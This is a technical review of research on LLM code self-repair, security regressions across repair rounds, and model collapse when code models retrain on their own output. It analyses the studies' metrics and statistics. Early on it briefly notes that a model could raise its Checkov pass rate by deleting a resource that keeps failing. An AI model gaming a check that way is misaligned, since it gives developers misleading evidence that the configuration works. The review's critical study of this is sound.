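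A model writes a Terraform configuration from a plain-English request. Terraform's validator checks the syntax, Checkov checks security, and the errors go back to the model for repair. The loop ends when everything passes or after five repairs. Agyekum and Santos ran 458 requests under 15 set-ups, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. This produced 5,968 timelines, each containing every version of one configuration, and 4,440 transitions, which are pairs of consecutive versions that both had Checkov results.

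The average share of checks passed rose by about ten points:

| Repairs so far | Timelines with results | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% |

Agyekum and Santos attribute the final dip to previously passing checks starting to fail, and they recommend stopping after three repairs. But each row averages over a different set of timelines, because a timeline ends early when it passes every check. Between the fourth and fifth repairs, 364 timelines drop out. If all 364 had perfect scores, the remaining 1,029 averaged only 77.5% after the fourth repair, and their 82.6% after the fifth would be a clear improvement. Some probably dropped out for other reasons, such as a syntax error that prevented a scan. The dip is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the earlier rows may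 understate the benefit of repair for the same reason.

The scores also don't measure whether the configurations worked. The team did not deploy them, so a model could raise its pass rate by deleting a resource that kept failing.

#### Two ways to count a regression

Direct evidence of harm has to come from individual checks. A regression here is a check that passed in one version and fails in the next. This definition becomes ambiguous when there are two buckets, because the same check can pass for one and fail for the other.

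The inclusive rule, which the paper calls standard, counts a regression if any resource passed the check before and any resource fails it after. The strict rule requires that the check passed for every resource it covered before and fails for every one after. The paper's own example is the first row below, and the other rows follow from the definitions:

| Before | After | Inclusive | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
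| Both buckets encrypted | One encrypted, one not | Regression | None |
| Both buckets encrypted | Neither encrypted | Regression | Regression |
| One encrypted, one not | No change | Regression | None |
| One bucket, encrypted | Same bucket, plus a new unencrypted one | Regression | None |

At least one regression appears in 13.8% of timelines under the inclusive rule and 3.3% under the strict rule. Agyekum and Santos call most of the difference a measurement artifact and defend 3.3% as the conservative figure. The third row is an artifact, since nothing changed. In the first row, however, a bucket has lost its encryption, which is a real regression. Agyekum and Santos acknowledge that the strict rule misses such losses, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures.

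The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. When the prompt included relevant passages from security guidance and Terraform documentation, Mistral Large had a regression in 351 of 929 timelines under the inclusive rule and in none under the strict rule.

Both percentages are also calculated over all 5,968 timelines, including those with no pair of versions to compare, which could not have shown a regression. Each of the 4,440 transitions belongs to one timeline, so at most 4,440 timelines had such a pair and at least 1,528 did not. Excluding those without a pair raises the rates to at least 18.5% and 4.4%. The rates per transition, 24.8% and 5.2%, avoid the problem.

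#### Regressions that disappear again

In 36.6% of the 2,639 regressions counted under the inclusive rule, the check passed again later in the same timeline. Four in five of these recoveries came at the next repair, which makes sense because the feedback loop includes a newly failing check in the next error report. The other 63.4% had not recovered by the end of the timeline, although no later repair could fix a regression introduced at the last one.

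The paper also reports that 1,698 timelines (28.5%) contain a check that oscillates, for example by passing, failing and passing again. Any such sequence includes a step from pass to fail, yet the paper counts only 823 timelines with a regression. The oscillation count may include pairs of versions that the regression count excludes, in which case the 13.8% regression rate could be too low.

Regressions tended to come with large rewrites. Transitions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the rest. In 79% of them, the model had added, removed or replaced whole resources, according to an automatic classifier whose labels nobody checked by hand. The feedback may have contributed to the regressions because it listed the checks that failed but not the ones that already passed, so a model rewriting a storage bucket to fix its logging was not reminded to keep the encryption.

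#### Why "best so far" hides the damage

According to Agyekum and Santos, earlier studies of Terraform repair could not have detected a decline in later rounds, because they reported the best result up to each round, which can never fall. Suppose a configuration passes 70% of its checks at first, 85% after one repair and 78% after two. The best-so-far scores are 70%, 85% and 85%, the same as if the pass rate had held steady after the first repair.

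The score is fair for a tool that saves every version and returns the best one, but a developer who takes the last version gets the 78% configuration.

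## Why the revision studies reach different answers

The experiments that found harm and the ones that found improvement mostly started from different code. Shukla and colleagues began with vetted programs, which could only get worse, while about 29% of the first drafts in the experiment by Datta and colleagues were insecure, so revision had many flaws to fix. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a re-evaluation of published techniques for improving generated code, includes an extreme case in which Llama 3 8B, a small open model, repeatedly repaired C programs with 44 flaws flagged by a static analyser. It fixed 68% of them (66% in the original study), but that score cannot show harm because it only counts fixes to flaws that were there at the start.

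### Two rates and a limit

A simple model shows how much the starting point can matter. Sort programs into secure and insecure, and suppose that in each round a secure program becomes insecure with probability $i$ and the model fixes an insecure one with probability $f$. If $s_n$ is the insecure share after $n$ rounds, then

$$s_{n+1} = (1-f)\,s_n + i\,(1-s_n)$$

The share stops changing when breakages equal repairs, that is, when $i(1-s) = fs$. Solving for $s$ gives the limit

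$$s^* = \frac{i}{i+f}$$

Subtracting $s^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows that the gap to the limit shrinks by the same factor every round:

$$s_n - s^* = (1-i-f)^n\,(s_0 - s^*)$$

Take the invented values $i = 0.03$ and $f = 0.12$. The limit is 20%, and each round closes 15% of the remaining gap:

| Insecure at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
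| 0% | 3.0% | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| 100% | 88.0% | 55.5% | 35.7% |

Using the same model and prompt, a team that started from clean code would report steady degradation, while a team that started with drafts of which 30% were insecure would report steady improvement. A team that started at 20% would report that revision has no effect, although each round would make 2.4% of its programs insecure and fix another 2.4%.

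Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation for the accuracy of answers that a model keeps revising. They tested it over five rounds on eight models, with tasks that included school mathematics, general knowledge and some programming. The predicted curves fitted well. For Llama 3 8B, they also set the starting accuracy by hand at six values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged on the same final value each time. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on mathematics problems, the limit was lower than the starting accuracy, so accuracy fell. They did not measure security, and the models got no outside feedback, so the results support the general shape of the curve but do not establish the values of $i$ and $f$ for insecure code.

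### What the model leaves out

The model holds $i$ and $f$ constant, but in practice they change. Datta and colleagues divide repairs by all programs, so dividing by only the insecure ones gives an estimate of $f$. For Qwen2.5-Coder, this estimate fell from about 0.29 in round 1 to between 0.15 and 0.21 in round 3, while $i$ rose from just under 0.01 to between 0.012 and 0.024. The round 1 rates imply a limit of about 3% insecure programs and the round 3 rates imply 7% to 10%, so extrapolating from round 1 would be too optimistic.

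*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) reports a similar slowdown over up to ten rounds of feedback from two analysers. Many programs resisted further improvement by the third or fourth round, and by the tenth the chance of another improvement was below 10%. (Improvement there includes readability and maintainability as well as security.)

The fix rate can fall even if no individual flaw gets harder to fix. Suppose half the insecure programs have a flaw that the model fixes 50% of the time and the other half have one that it fixes 5% of the time. The average fix rate for the programs that are still insecure is 27.5% in round 1, 20.5% in round 2 and 14.8% in round 3, because the hard flaws make up a growing share of those left.

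The rate of new failures doesn't rise or fall steadily across repairs either. In the Terraform experiment by Agyekum and Santos, under their inclusive rule, at least one passing check started to fail in 22.8% of first repairs, 29.5% of third repairs and 20.8% of fifth repairs.

Both rates also depend on the instruction and the feedback. A scanner report should raise $f$, and a request for new features should raise $i$, so each combination of language model, instruction and feedback has its own limit. In the two-rate model, a program with one flaw and a program with six count as equally insecure.

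### The starting point is only part of it

Comparing only the programs that were secure to begin with removes the difference in starting points, and the results still disagree. Among Qwen2.5-Coder's secure programs, about 1% became insecure in round 1. Shukla and colleagues report an average of 2.1 flaws per program in the first rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Flaw counts can't go below zero, so with that mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of programs with at least one flaw must be at least $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, or about 84%. (This assumes that the 0.9 describes the spread between programs.)

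Part of the gap between 1% and 84% must come from the different models and instructions. But Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o, with the same four kinds of instruction and the same temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. About two in five of their chains got worse over ten rounds. A constant $i$ of under 6% per round would be enough to produce that result if the model never repaired anything.

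The main remaining differences between these two experiments are the programs and the detectors. Only Shukla and colleagues used C, and Chen and colleagues relied on Semgrep alone. A language model reviewing the same GPT-4o chains flagged substantially more problems than Semgrep did. The choice of detector may therefore matter at least as much as the starting code, although C's memory errors probably account for some of the difference in results.

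### More chains worse, fewer flaws in total

The two groups of studies also summarise their results differently. In the invented example that starts with 30% of programs insecure, 11.2% of all programs have gone from secure to insecure after ten rounds, and 19.3% have gone the other way. A paper that reports the share of programs that got worse would give a degradation rate of 11.2%, while one that reports net gain would give an improvement of 8 percentage points for the same programs.

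Chen and colleagues' results show the same split, and their averages give a rough idea of its size. DeepSeek-V3's chains lost about 12 flaws in total. The four that got worse gained at least four flaws between them, so the others must have lost at least 16. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, six chains got worse while the total fell by about one, so the others must have lost at least seven.

Odder still, Claude's average flaw count fell in only one of six categories, database programs, which was its weakest area. In the other five, it rose slightly, by between 0.02 and 0.13 flaws per chain. The database count could fall only because Semgrep had already flagged critical or high-severity problems in some of the original programs, which were supposed to have complete defences.

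The more useful summary depends on the reader. Someone who maintains a single program should care about the share of programs that got worse, since removing a flaw from another program doesn't protect theirs. A company that revises thousands of programs has more reason to care about the total, preferably weighted by severity. Publishing both the share that improved and the share that got worse would serve both readers.

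### Longer programs, more flaws

Programs often grow as a model revises them, and a longer program has more places for flaws. How much of the degradation this explains is unclear, because the two published correlations are far apart:

| | Shukla and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of change | Increase in complexity | Lines added plus lines deleted |
| Measure of security | Number of flaws | Degradation |
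| Instructions | All four together | Each one separately |
| Correlation | 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.16 |

These numbers don't contradict each other. Complexity here includes the number of separate paths through a program, which rises when a model adds features. Chen and colleagues measure rewriting by counting both removed and added lines, so replacing 40 lines with 40 others counts as 80, even though the program's length stays the same.

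Separating the instructions also removes much of the pattern. Feature requests changed 79.6 lines on average, vague requests 60.5, speed requests 40.6 and security requests 36.4. Their degradation rates follow the same order, and the correlation between the four averages and those rates is about 0.95. Four points are very few, and the instruction may affect both the number of lines changed and the degradation rate. Asking for features produces more new code and more flaws, but this doesn't show that a large revision is riskier than a small one in response to the same request.

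Shukla and colleagues did adjust for the instruction in their regression, and complexity remained the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.28 for the iteration number. They found 14.3% more flaws for every 10% increase in complexity. If that ratio held for larger increases, complexity would have to slightly more than double to explain the whole rise from 2.1 to 6.2 flaws per program. That seems plausible for a program that gained several features, but less so for one the model was only asked to speed up.

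One response is to count flaws per thousand lines instead of per program. Suppose a 100-line program with two flaws grows to 250 lines with four. The count doubles, but the density falls from 20 to 16 flaws per thousand lines. An attacker can exploit any of the four, so the program is probably less safe, even if the new code has fewer flaws per line than the old.

Another problem with density is that it tends to fall as files get larger. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) measured this in cloud configurations. In 634 files written by people, scanners reported 4.51 problems per resource in files with a single resource, but 1.10 in files with twenty or more. Density also fell with size across 1,196 files written by models. A program that grows over ten rounds could therefore show falling density even if the model kept writing code the same way. Comments also lower density. *Security of LLM-generated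 Code* (2026) notes that the tools it compared annotated their code with comments, which add lines but don't affect security.

Raw counts can mislead just as badly. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model had the fewest problems in Shaw's comparison because it produced almost no usable configuration, but it had the most problems per resource. Shaw's solution is to compare files of similar size. For revision studies, this would mean comparing a program after ten rounds of revision with one of similar length and features that the model wrote in a single attempt.

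### An experiment that would decide

The experiment would start from matched pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure, such as those Peng and colleagues wrote for their 119 tasks. Researchers would put both versions through ten rounds under the same conditions. Round 1 would give direct estimates of $i$ from the secure versions and $f$ from the insecure ones. Following each program through the later rounds would show how these rates change.

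Studies that start from clean code mostly give the model no feedback, and studies that start from flawed code mostly do, so nobody can separate the effect of the starting code from the effect of feedback. To separate them, each pair of clean and flawed programs should go through the revision loop with a vague instruction, with a feature request and with a scanner report.

The experiment also needs a no-change control, in which the model is told to return the program unchanged. If the flaw count rises in this group, the cause is a copying error or an inconsistent detector. This control matters most when a language model reviews the code, because it may report different problems when it reads the same code twice. A second control, in which the model writes the final program from scratch with all the requested features, should be used to separate the effect of revision from the effect of program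 size.

Studies should keep at least one detector out of the feedback and use attack tests to check whether the flaws are real. Using several scanners is better than using one because their counts can differ. On the same 1,196 files, two of Shaw's scanners each reported about 14,000 problems and the third reported 10,753.

Repeated runs matter because many of the effects are small. Agyekum and Santos ran each of their configurations once and estimate that their figures could shift by 2 to 5 percentage points on a rerun. When *Beyond Passing Tests* repeated a test of one security technique, the share of outputs that passed the detector fell from 90.9% to 87.9%. This 3-point drop is nearly as large as the share of DeepSeek-V3's chains that got worse. With 119 secure programs and a true $i$ of 3%, a single run would produce only three or four breakages in round 1, and the margin of error would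 be about three points either way. Ten runs would cut the margin to about one point, or somewhat more because runs on the same task tend to give similar results.

If repeated revision under the same instruction led to about the same share of insecure programs whether it started from secure or insecure code, the studies' different starting points would explain much of their disagreement. Comparing that share with how often the model's first drafts are insecure would then show whether revision helps. If the share settles at 20%, for example, revision helps on average when 30% of first drafts are insecure, but when only 10% are, a developer would do better to discard the revised program and ask for a new one.

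## The case that retraining on self-generated code degrades the model

Self-refinement leaves the model unchanged, but each round of self-training changes the model that writes the next round's training data. If the first round makes the model a little worse at database code, the second trains it on slightly worse database code.

The worry that such a loop runs downhill comes from research on generative models in general, most of it on text and images.

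### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe how models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose touch with the original data. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the tails, meaning the rare outputs. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. Three kinds of error can build up over the generations:

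- A finite sample of a model's output leaves some rare things out, and the next model can't learn what isn't there. Shumailov and colleagues regard this sampling error as the main cause.
- The model may be too simple for the data. A single bell curve can't fit data with two peaks, however much data there is.
- The training procedure may miss the best fit, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

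They tested this on OPT-125m, a small open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue every block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the dataset with 64 tokens of its own. They trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on those continuations, had it write the next dataset, and repeated the process. By generation 9, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

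Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as unsure as if it had to pick each token from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28 over the generations, but the paper elsewhere gives 34 for the first model, so the exact size of the decline in performance is unclear. Mixing in 10% of the original data limited the damage.

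Later generations of the model produced more of the output to which the original model assigned high probability, but also a growing amount that the original would never have produced. A collapsing model's output can therefore become less varied while its errors accumulate.

### Drift without a direction

To isolate sampling error, Shumailov and colleagues analyse an idealised model that copies the frequencies in its training data exactly. In the earlier example, 45 of the 64 lookup functions used a placeholder and 19 used concatenation. Such a model trained on them would use the placeholder 70% of the time, but by chance its own 64 programs might include 41 or 50 placeholder versions. The next model would copy that new share. The number would keep changing at random from round to round until it reached 0 or 64, and then it would stay there because only one version would be left to copy.

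With sampling error alone, each version's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, whether or not it is secure. The placeholder version would therefore be the one left in 70% of such loops, and the average share of secure code across many loops would not change. Sampling error is also slow to eliminate common versions. With 64 samples per round, one version would take about 80 rounds on average to replace the other.

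### How often an idiom goes missing

Rare options can vanish much sooner. If an output has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$:

| Share of samples with the idiom | Samples where it could appear | Chance that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 12% |
| 3 in 10 | 20 | 0.08% |

For secure idioms, the rows with 20 samples are probably more realistic. Even in a training set of 5,000 programs, only those that query a database can show how to query one safely. If there are 20 of those and the model uses the secure idiom 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that the training set contains no example of it. Under exact copying, the loss would be permanent, and there is roughly a 50% chance that it has happened by round 5. Samples for the same prompt also tend to resemble each other,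 so the real chances of a miss are probably higher than the formula gives.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, extend this arithmetic to a model that must learn many items, some far rarer than others. They assume that the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. $T_0$ samples then cover only about the $T_0^{1/\beta}$ most common items. With $\beta = 1.5$, 5,000 samples cover roughly the top 300 items, and ten times as many samples cover only about the top 1,400.

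Now let $n$ generations pass, each with $T_0$ samples, and train a final model on $T$ samples from the last of them. Its error on the original data is approximately

$$E \approx T^{-c} + n\,T_0^{-c}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The term $T^{-c}$ is the ordinary error from limited data. The other term grows by the same amount with every generation. Sampling more from the last generation doesn't reduce it, because those samples can't contain what earlier generations lost.

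Dohmatob and colleagues derived this result for a simplified model that memorises examples, but they saw similar patterns in real models. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learned less from each successive generation of synthetic Wikipedia text. They also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare in such data, and a model trained only on generated examples failed to learn some of the divisors that a model trained on clean data had learned.

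### Sampling settings favour the common option

Developers rarely sample from a model's raw probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen limit, and drops the rest. Dohmatob and colleagues set both temperature and top-p to 0.9 for Llama 2.

Suppose the choice between a secure idiom and an insecure one depends on a single token, and the model picks the secure one 10% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 lowers that to 8.0%. If each new model reproduced the frequencies in its training data exactly and was sampled at the same temperature, the share would fall to 2.4% after five rounds. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove the secure idiom from the data entirely, because once the insecure token's probability reaches 90%, no other token can be sampled.

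More samples don't help with this, since the sampling settings shift the output in the same direction every time. But the shift is towards the majority, so at a temperature of 0.9, a secure idiom that starts at 70% would rise to about 81% in five rounds.

A developer might not notice either change. If one benchmark task in a thousand depends on a rare output, losing that output lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Swapping a parameterised query for a concatenated one might not lower the score at all, because both versions pass the functional tests. Shumailov and colleagues show that the tails of the distribution disappear first. A reasonable further inference is that average scores can look healthy in the meantime.

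### Missing from the data but not from the weights

Assuming exact copying treats a language model as a table of counts, which overstates how easily an idiom is lost. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that already encode the idiom. A round without any database code does little to directly change how the model queries databases, so the idiom can reappear in the next round's samples.

If the model kept using the secure idiom in 10% of database programs and wrote 20 of them per round, the idiom would be absent from five rounds in a row in only about one in 40,000 loops. Under exact copying, it would be gone by the fifth round in about half of them. Real self-training should fall between these extremes, depending on how strongly each round pulls the model towards its own samples.

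If all 20 database programs build their queries by concatenating strings, the model trains on 20 insecure examples, which is worse than training on no database code at all.

Shumailov and colleagues expected fine-tuning OPT-125m on its own text to change the model only moderately, because training kept the weights close to the original and there was little to learn from that text. The model still got worse, even though each generation started from a fresh copy of OPT-125m. A loop that keeps fine-tuning the same weights lacks that reset, and training on other material can gradually overwrite skills that the new data doesn't cover.

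### Five rounds on four code models

The closest thing to a direct test on code is *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), in which Song, Cai and Zhao retrained four open models on their own programs. SantaCoder has 1.1 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5 billion, StarCoder2 3 billion and Code Llama 7 billion. In each round, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. They ran five rounds under each of five rules:

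- No gate, so every program goes into the training set.
- A compile gate, which accepts a program if Python can compile it.
- A quality gate, which rejects very short or repetitive programs.
- A perplexity self-gate. The model writes 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter that it finds most predictable.
- A good-or-bad self-gate. The model again writes 20,000 programs, and keeps the quarter for which it most strongly prefers the label "good" to the label "bad".

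The compile and quality gates are external gates. The team's main benchmarks were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python problems with functional tests. These are the HumanEval+ scores before training and after round 5:

| | Start | No gate | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
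| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

All 20 runs ended well below where they started, as did the runs on MBPP+, where SantaCoder fell from 29.4% to 1.9% without a gate. On a set of harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to zero.

#### Too fast for sampling error

Qwen2.5-Coder lost 33 points on HumanEval+, which is too much for sampling error to explain. If a third of a model's programs were correct and the model learned to copy 5,000 of its own samples exactly in each round, that share would typically shift by about one and a half percentage points over five rounds.

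The timing is also odd, because in 19 of the 20 runs more than half of the total loss on HumanEval+ came in round 1, before any model had trained on a retrained model's output. Something about even a single round of this fine-tuning was very damaging.

One possible cause of the degradation is overtraining on a small dataset. The reported loss was below 0.06 in 92 of the 100 training rounds, which would mean that the model gave each correct next token a probability of about 94% or more on average. The loss could be that low because the model had nearly memorised its 5,000 programs, or because the code was very repetitive.

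Song and colleagues report no control run that could settle this. They could have fine-tuned each model on 5,000 human-written programs for the same 3,000 steps. If the scores had dropped as far in round 1, the cause would be the fine-tuning rather than the source of the code.

Some evidence suggests that repetition did further harm. In 19 of the 20 runs, the score was lower after round 5 than after round 1, and without a gate the scores of all four models kept falling. Qwen2.5-Coder's ungated score was still 26.2% after round 1. But later rounds also involved more fine-tuning steps, so they would need the same control.

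#### Compiling is a low bar

For Qwen2.5-Coder in round 5, the compile gate raised the share of accepted programs that passed an execution check from 33.4% to 89.8%, but the model trained on this code still got worse.

The execution check was lenient, however. In a more detailed breakdown, Song and colleagues ran 500 programs produced after ten rounds of a compile-gated loop and counted 89.4% as passing, including the 78.0% that stopped because a library was missing. Those failures may reflect the test machine more than the code. Only 11.4% of the programs ran to the end without an error.

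A program can compile and run without errors but still give the wrong answer, such as a lookup function that returns the wrong user's email address. None of the five rules required programs to pass functional tests, so these results don't show what happens when self-training accepts only programs that pass them.

### Gates as reweighting

Song and colleagues also give a general description of what any gate does to the training data. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and let $r(x,c)$ be the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

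$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,r(x,c)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,r(x,c')$$

where $Z(x)$ is the overall share of programs that the gate accepts for the task. A gate can't add anything that the model doesn't write. It can only raise the share of some programs at the expense of others.

Suppose a model writes a secure, parameterised lookup 70% of the time and an insecure, concatenated one 30% of the time. A filter that only checks whether code compiles accepts both, so the training set keeps the 70:30 split. Suppose instead that the model filters its own code and accepts 60% of the parameterised lookups but 90% of the concatenated ones, perhaps because it rates the shorter code as cleaner. The training set then contains 42% of the original samples as secure lookups and 27% as insecure ones, so the secure share falls from 70% to 61%.

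If the self-gate accepts both with probability 0.8, the ratio is 0.56 to 0.24, and the split is 70:30 again. This is the idea behind the paper's main theorem. When a self-gate gives the same acceptance probability $\kappa(x)$ to everything the model is likely to write for a task, $Z(x) = \kappa(x)$. The two cancel, leaving $q(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x)$, so training with the gate is the same as training without one.

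That one-line proof would apply to any gate that treats all of a model's programs alike. Song and colleagues suspect that self-gates gradually start to do this as the model changes, because language models tend to prefer text in their own style. As a model's style narrows, it would accept more and more of what it writes.

Their evidence for this is weak. They say that the good-or-bad gate's acceptance scores rose while its benchmark results fell, but their tables do not include those scores. The tables list a pass rate of 25% in every round because the gate keeps the top quarter. Keeping the top quarter would be equivalent to having no gate only if the scores were tied or unrelated to the programs. The share passing the perplexity gate did rise for SantaCoder, from 17% to 24%, but for StarCoder2 it was 24% in both the first and last rounds. On HumanEval+, the good-or-bad gate finished ahead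 of the other four rules for three of the four models, which would be surprising if it had stopped working.

The paper also includes a more hopeful result for self-gates. Suppose a self-gate's acceptance probabilities are always within $\varepsilon$ of a good external gate's, and the external gate accepts at least a share $z_0$ of the model's output for each task. Then the absolute differences between the training distributions the two gates produce add up to at most $2\varepsilon/z_0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $z_0 = 0.5$, the total is at most 0.2, so at most a tenth of the training data would be different. The guarantee weakens as the model gets worse, because a good gate then accepts less of the model's output.

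### One run per setting

The ranking of the gates deserves little weight. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama got their best final scores with no gate, and less than half those scores with the compile gate. Each combination of model and gate appears to have been run only once. A table labeled as additional robustness runs contains exactly the same numbers as the main results.

The scores are also coarser than the paper suggests. It describes sampling 200 answers per problem, which should produce finely graded averages, but every HumanEval+ score in its tables corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 164, as if the model had answered each one once. On that reading, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 61 problems at the start and ended at 7 without a gate, 16 with the compile gate and 20 with the good-or-bad gate. The drops from 61 are far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between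 16 and 20 could easily be.

An experiment that randomly reversed some of the compile gate's decisions shows how noisy single runs can be. With 5% of decisions reversed, Qwen2.5-Coder kept only 4% of its starting score on HumanEval, the original version of the benchmark, which has fewer tests. With 10% reversed it kept 18%, and with 20% it kept 26%, slightly more than the 23% it kept when the gate worked properly. A faulty gate seems unlikely to be better than a working one, so differences of this size between single runs probably mean little.

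All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. Larger models might resist damage better, or a similar fine-tuning recipe might degrade them just as quickly. Among these four, size doesn't reliably predict the damage. Qwen2.5-Coder started with the best scores and lost the most on HumanEval+. The smaller SantaCoder lost the fewest percentage points on that benchmark because its starting score was the lowest.

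### Ten generations of Python

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) surveys common mistakes in security research on language models. Of the 72 papers it reviews, 10 trained a model on model-generated data without discussing the risk of collapse. The researchers then ran a longer loop on a smaller model to test whether the collapse described by Shumailov and colleagues also occurs in code.

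They fine-tuned the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 50,000 Python samples. The resulting model wrote a new dataset of the same size, the next model trained on that, and so on for ten generations. They did not filter the generated samples, and they used no original data after the first generation. The starting dataset's name indicates that an earlier model, StarCoder2, wrote those samples too, and that the dataset's makers filtered them by running the code.

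The team then used the model trained on the original dataset to measure the perplexity of every later generation's programs. The average and spread of perplexity both rose from generation to generation. The team graphed these results but didn't give the numerical averages, so the size of the rise is hard to compare with other studies.

Rising perplexity means that the first model assigned lower probability to the later programs. They may have been broken, repetitive in an unusual way, or just different. The team didn't run them, so the graph alone doesn't show which.

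Later programs were harder for the first model to predict, which suggests that errors were accumulating, like the improbable text from the later OPT-125m models. If the models had only been narrowing towards common kinds of program, later programs should have been easier for it to predict. The larger effect of the errors would hide any loss of rare idioms.

The experiments by Song and colleagues show a faint sign of narrowing. Without a gate, the training loss was lower in round 5 than in round 1 for all four models, and for StarCoder2 it halved. Each model's own programs apparently became more predictable to the model. Narrowing would have this effect, but continued training also makes a model more confident, and the paper does not directly measure how varied the programs were. It also gives a theoretical argument that repeated retraining concentrates variation in a model's internal representations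 into fewer directions. The argument relies on a linear approximation, and the team did not test it against the trained models.

### Broken programs and insecure ones

Neither team counted vulnerabilities, nor does any other study of repeated self-training appear to have done so. Song and colleagues include security among the requirements of an ideal gate, which should reject code that handles untrusted data insecurely, for example, but they didn't measure security. Evertz and colleagues warn that a degraded model might introduce subtle bugs or vulnerabilities. Their perplexity results are compatible with that warning but don't test it.

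A fall in benchmark scores is poor evidence of a fall in security, because most programs that fail functional tests are useless rather than dangerous. Suppose 37 of 100 programs work at the start and 11 of those are insecure, while after five rounds of retraining only 4 work and 1 of those is insecure. The number of working but insecure programs has dropped from 11 to 1. The insecure share of working programs has changed little, from 30% to 25%, and four programs are too few to make even that change meaningful.

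A model that has collapsed this far is also unlikely to cause much harm, since any developer who ran a benchmark would notice and go back to the old weights. The bigger security risk would be a model in early collapse that still passes its functional tests but has stopped using some of the rarer safe ways to write code. Such a model is possible in theory. In the published code experiments, the general decline was so steep that early collapse would have been hard to see even if someone had looked for it.

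## The case that checked outputs and retained data prevent collapse

In most of the loops in the previous section, each model after the first round trained only on new model-written text or code. None of the gates in the code experiments required a program to give the right answer. A developer using self-training in practice would probably keep the original data and discard programs that fail their tests. There are good theoretical reasons to expect both precautions to help.

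### Adding data instead of replacing it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of building each round's training set. Replacement uses only the previous model's output, while accumulation adds that output to the original data and all earlier batches.

The contrast is clearest in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The first model fits $T$ real data points, whose outputs contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then predicts outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size added, and the next model fits those. If $E_1 = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$ is the first model's expected error, the error of the $n$-th model is

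$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.645\,E_1$$

The accumulated error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller share of the training data. By round $n$ the pool holds $n-1$ old batches, whose best fit is the previous model, and one new batch, whose best fit is the previous model plus some noise. The new model therefore moves by only $1/n$ of that noise. This adds a squared error proportional to $1/n^2$, and the sum of these terms over all rounds is finite.

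A larger training set explains only part of the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a purely synthetic dataset that grows at the same rate as the accumulated one but always comes from the latest model. Its error grows roughly like the sum of $1/i$, which has no upper limit. As multiples of $E_1$:

| Rounds of retraining | Replacement | Growing synthetic set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
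| 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.0 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.2 | 1.64 |

The same reasoning applies to the 64 lookup functions, 45 of which used a placeholder. If each round replaces the pool with exact copies of its programs, one version eventually disappears. If each round instead added 64 new programs to the pool, the secure share would typically stay within about five percentage points of its original 70%, however long the loop ran. It could never reach zero, because the 45 original programs would remain in the pool.

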